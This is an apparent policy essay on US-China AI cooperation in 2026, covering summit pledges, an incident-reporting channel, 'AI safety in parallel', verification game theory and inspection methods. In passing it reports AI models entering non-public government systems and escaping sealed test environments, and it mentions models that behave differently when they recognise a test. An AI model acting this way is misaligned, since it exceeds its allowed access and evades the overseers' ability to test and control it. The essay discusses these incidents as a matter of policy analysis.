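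The accounts of Shenzhen differ the most. Trump used the phrase "minimum guardrails" in a television interview, BigGo Finance reported, while the military pledge comes from Bessent. According to AsiaOne, he told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, but also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A ship's defences that automatically fire at incoming missiles would break the first version of the pledge but comply with the second.

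Xinhua's report of the meeting, republished in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), mentions neither agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report does say that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship, so it distinguishes between what they agreed to do and what Xi said they should do.

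Bessent may have reported the pledge accurately despite their silence. Xinhua also left out the notification proposal on September 20, yet Beijing confirmed an incident channel six days later. Bessent has a reason to make results sound firm, and Beijing may not want to adopt American wording just after a new chip rule. But until China confirms the pledge in its own words, Washington would find it hard to accuse Beijing of breaking it.

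It is also unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Two days before the summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. No account of a separate session seems to have appeared since.

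### An alarm that nobody has defined

The incident channel is the year's most concrete result. In June an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, Beijing might well have taken it for an American attack. A quick message from Washington could have given Chinese officials another explanation to check.

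EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) points out that the governments have not said which incidents count, who would staff the channel, or what the recipient of an alert should do. Earlier lines of communication have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan left out the private sector. This is a serious gap because an AI company will usually learn of an incident before its government does.

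Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, said the system does not require the two sides to establish strategic trust first, only to acknowledge "shared vulnerabilities". That seems right, since a government that receives a false or incomplete alert loses very little. Joining is weak evidence of a government's motives because it carries so little risk, but using the system might be stronger evidence. If Beijing reported an embarrassing failure in a Chinese model that Americans had not noticed, it would be disclosing something that a government interested only in appearances would keep secret.

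### AI safety in parallel

The most developed approach to cooperation without trust is "AI safety in parallel", which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment proposes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each government makes its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it considers this essential to its own security. The most important decisions happen inside each country, and a binding agreement would be a bonus.

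One purpose of talks between the governments would be to make both countries better at safety, for example by sharing ways to test whether a model can evade human control. Some tests come close to instructions for building the dangerous ability they test for, so Sheehan suggests weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability. A technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. If technical exchanges were too risky, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

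The other purpose is to show each side what the other is doing. Leaders who know nothing about a rival's safeguards tend to assume that it has none and is racing recklessly, which gives them a reason to race too. Sheehan argues that a long conversation often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, though he does not expect Americans to take a Chinese official's word that Beijing is testing for it. Technical understanding is hard to fake in front of experts, but an official can understand a danger well and still choose to accept it.

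At a Brookings Institution discussion in October, Sheehan gave two examples of suitable subjects: models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and test environments that models cannot escape. Both countries need help with the second, since OpenAI's agents and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both escaped from sealed environments that summer. Better test environments also do little to make models more capable. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

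The parallel approach may not calm either side, even if it makes each more aware of what the other is doing. Sheehan's argument works best where the truth is better than the other side fears. If Chinese officials learned how little federal law requires of American developers, or Americans learned how few Chinese models get safety tests before release, they might worry more.

A second difficulty is that self-interest alone will lead to too little prevention. An AI disaster that began in one country could harm the other as well, but each government will mostly count its own losses when it decides how much to spend on preventing one. A government will adopt an inexpensive test without being asked, but it is much less likely to delay a model by six months if its rival will use those months to pull ahead. An agreement would be most useful in the second case. Sheehan accepts that his approach might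 prove insufficient.

### Chinese versions of the same idea

Xiao Qian takes a similar position from the Chinese side. She considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and recommends steps that would all fit within Sheehan's plan: technical exchanges on evaluating models, a shared vocabulary for risks, and joint or separate rehearsals for an AI crisis.

They are harder to reconcile with Xiao's observation that China's diplomatic culture more often treats trust as a precondition for cooperation. George Chen, a partner at the American consultancy The Asia Group, made a similar point about the September talks, predicting that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Yet Beijing accepted an incident channel within a week of Washington announcing the proposal, and less than three weeks after the accusations about distillation. Trust is apparently not a precondition for small steps,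 as Sun's comment also suggests. It may still be one for inspections or limits on development, which neither government has publicly proposed to the other.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts more weight on reciprocity. She supports exchanges on incident reports, model testing methods and ways to detect faked video, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk-assessment frameworks that the United States had defined alone. The domestic safety work Sheehan describes doesn't need reciprocity, because each side would do it anyway, but exchanges of information do, because otherwise the side that shares more will feel exploited.

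Cai's demand is also fairly easy to meet, since the two governments can take turns. If the Americans present a test for deception in models, the Chinese could present one from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and both could run the two tests on their own models. Her insistence that AI governance include developing countries and not become a closed club is harder to meet. Kratsios has warned against letting the dialogue drift towards global governance, so the two governments may have to leave the role of developing countries out of it.

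### How verification changes the problem

The agreements described so far are safe to try because neither country would lose much if the other cheated. Verification matters most for agreements that limit AI development, because a country that complied could lose much more if the other cheated.

In the simple game described earlier, a country gets 4 if both show restraint, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if p, the chance that the rival is sincere, is above one half.

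Suppose the two countries sign a one-year agreement, with monitoring that would catch a cheat a fifth of the way through, after about ten weeks. The honest country would then give up its restraint, and both would race for the rest of the year. It would get 0 for a fifth of the year and 1 for the other four fifths, which is 0.8 overall. Restraint is now worth

4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 3.2p,

and racing is still worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Restraint is better when 0.8 + 3.2p is greater than 1 + 2p. That means 1.2p must be greater than 0.2, so p must be above one sixth, or about 17 percent.

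The imaginary American analyst who, after a speech, saw a 31 percent chance that Beijing was sincere would have refused the original bargain. The analyst should accept it with this monitoring, despite learning nothing new about Beijing's motives.

If the monitoring would detect racing by the analyst's own country just as quickly, racing alone also becomes less attractive. Its payoff is 3 for ten weeks and 1 afterwards, or 1.4 overall, and the threshold drops to one fourteenth.

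Verification may give even a strategic rival a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose the rival values racing alone at 5 and mutual restraint at 4. Without monitoring, it would cheat. If it expected to be caught after ten weeks, cheating would be worth only 1.8, so it would do better to comply as long as it expected the other side to comply too.

Monitoring helps less when the loser might lose everything. If being exploited for the whole year has a payoff of −20, detecting the cheating after ten weeks lowers the threshold only from 95 percent to 81 percent. The calculation also assumes that a country can catch up once it discovers the cheating. This assumption becomes less plausible as AI does more of the work of AI research, because a rival could use a secret ten-week lead to speed up its own research further.

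James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubts that the two countries are ready for such agreements. Asked at the Brookings event whether arms control was a suitable framework, he said, "The short answer is no." He thought the two sides saw the risks too differently and lacked the data for such negotiations, and he preferred to discuss standards and guidelines. He is probably right for now, but shared standards would be a necessary first step towards verification because inspectors need a defined limit to check against.

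### What inspectors would see

The methods that reveal most about an AI programme also tend to give a spy the most to steal.

| Method | What it could show | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | Very little that is not already visible |
| Counting chips in data centres | How much compute a country has declared | Suppliers, shortages and smuggled chips |
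| Testing released models | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards | Little for open-weight models, and some weaknesses of closed ones |
| Testing unreleased models on the developer's premises | The same, before release | How advanced the next model is |
| Checking samples of training records | Whether a declared training run was as small as promised | Parts of the code and data |
| Access like an employee's | Nearly everything at that site | Nearly everything at that site |

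Under the training-record method, the developer would regularly give inspectors a digital fingerprint of its records during training, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the records later. Inspectors could then request the records from a few randomly chosen moments and repeat that part of the computation to see whether it matched, so they would see only fragments of the records. This method would not reveal a training run in a data centre that the country had never declared, so inspectors would also need satellites and chip counts.

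A limit on compute would be easier to check than a limit on capability. Alder's inspectors could count Birch's chips without seeing its models. To enforce a capability limit, they would have to test Birch's unreleased models, and they would learn how close Birch was to catching up.

The military pledge would be even harder to verify. An inspector could watch an officer approve a strike in a demonstration, but could not easily rule out a setting that removes the officer in wartime. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and has suggested agreeing on more detailed red lines. Detailed rules would at least make a breach easier to recognise.

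Suppose that in this game a country that admits inspectors loses 0.4 to espionage, whether or not its rival cheats. Restraint is then worth 0.4 + 3.2p, and the threshold rises from one sixth back to one half. That loss is only a tenth of the value of mutual restraint, but it cancels the whole benefit of catching the cheat early. Countries may therefore do better with a cruder method of verification if it leaks no secrets.

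### Acts that would tell sincerity from strategy

Verification allows cooperation without knowledge of motives, but some acts could work as separating signals and reveal those motives.

| Act | Main cost | Could it be faked? | Begun by December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing keeps talking with chips off the agenda | A chance to press for relief | Easily, by raising chips elsewhere | Partly |
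| Beijing sends technical staff | Leaks, and less control for diplomats | Job titles yes, expertise hardly | Not visibly |
| Beijing limits its riskiest open releases | Foreign users and goodwill | With difficulty | By one company |
| Washington binds its own laboratories | Some of its lead | Yes, with weak enforcement | Only in California |
| Washington admits China to shared testing work | Control over standards | Yes, with token invitations | Promised in part |
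| Washington publishes fixed criteria for chip controls | A bargaining tool | Yes, by rewriting them | Not for safety |

The first act tests whether Beijing is after chips. The Chinese side joined the Shenzhen meeting three days after Washington tightened the controls, which is mildly encouraging, although the summit also covered trade and Taiwan. A better test comes in February, when the 90-day deadline for foreign data centres to obtain licences expires. If Beijing only wanted chips, it would probably suspend the AI dialogue or make it conditional on relief from the controls. Sheehan advises walking away if Chinese officials want to discuss only chips. However, continued talks would not rule out that Beijing is playing for time, since a government doing that would also want to keep talking.

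The choice of delegates is quick and easy to check. He Lifeng and Bessent are economic officials, and they discussed AI at a meeting about trade. If China sent people who had run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests, American engineers would soon know whether they were there to solve problems. Washington would have to send engineers as well, or the exchange would repeat the Geneva mismatch in reverse.

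Limiting open releases would be a greater sacrifice for Beijing. Moonshot made a start by removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the government's October draft makes future open releases easy, so the state has not yet accepted this sacrifice. It would do so if it blocked a popular model that had failed a test for catastrophic misuse.

A binding federal rule would be the clearest American answer to Beijing's accusation. If Congress required outside safety tests before release, and the government delayed a leading American model under that law, Chinese officials could no longer say that safety rules restrict only China. The administration is moving away from such a rule, as Trump showed in Shenzhen when he rejected strong regulation.

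Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods comes closest to the shared work that Washington excluded China from in 2024. Only giving presentations would require little of the United States, but letting Chinese experts help write a common test and then applying it to American models would mean giving up some control over what counts as dangerous. A government that wanted to use safety standards against Chinese companies would not want to give up that control.

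Published safety criteria would show what the chip controls are for. Washington already publishes technical limits for chips and conditions for buyers of the H200, but none of them concerns AI safety. Washington could state, for instance, that a Chinese data centre may buy a given chip if it accepts monitoring and its models pass certain tests. Beijing might still refuse, as it largely has with the H200. But if Chinese companies met the criteria and Washington then changed them, Beijing would have much better evidence than it has now that the controls are meant to contain China.
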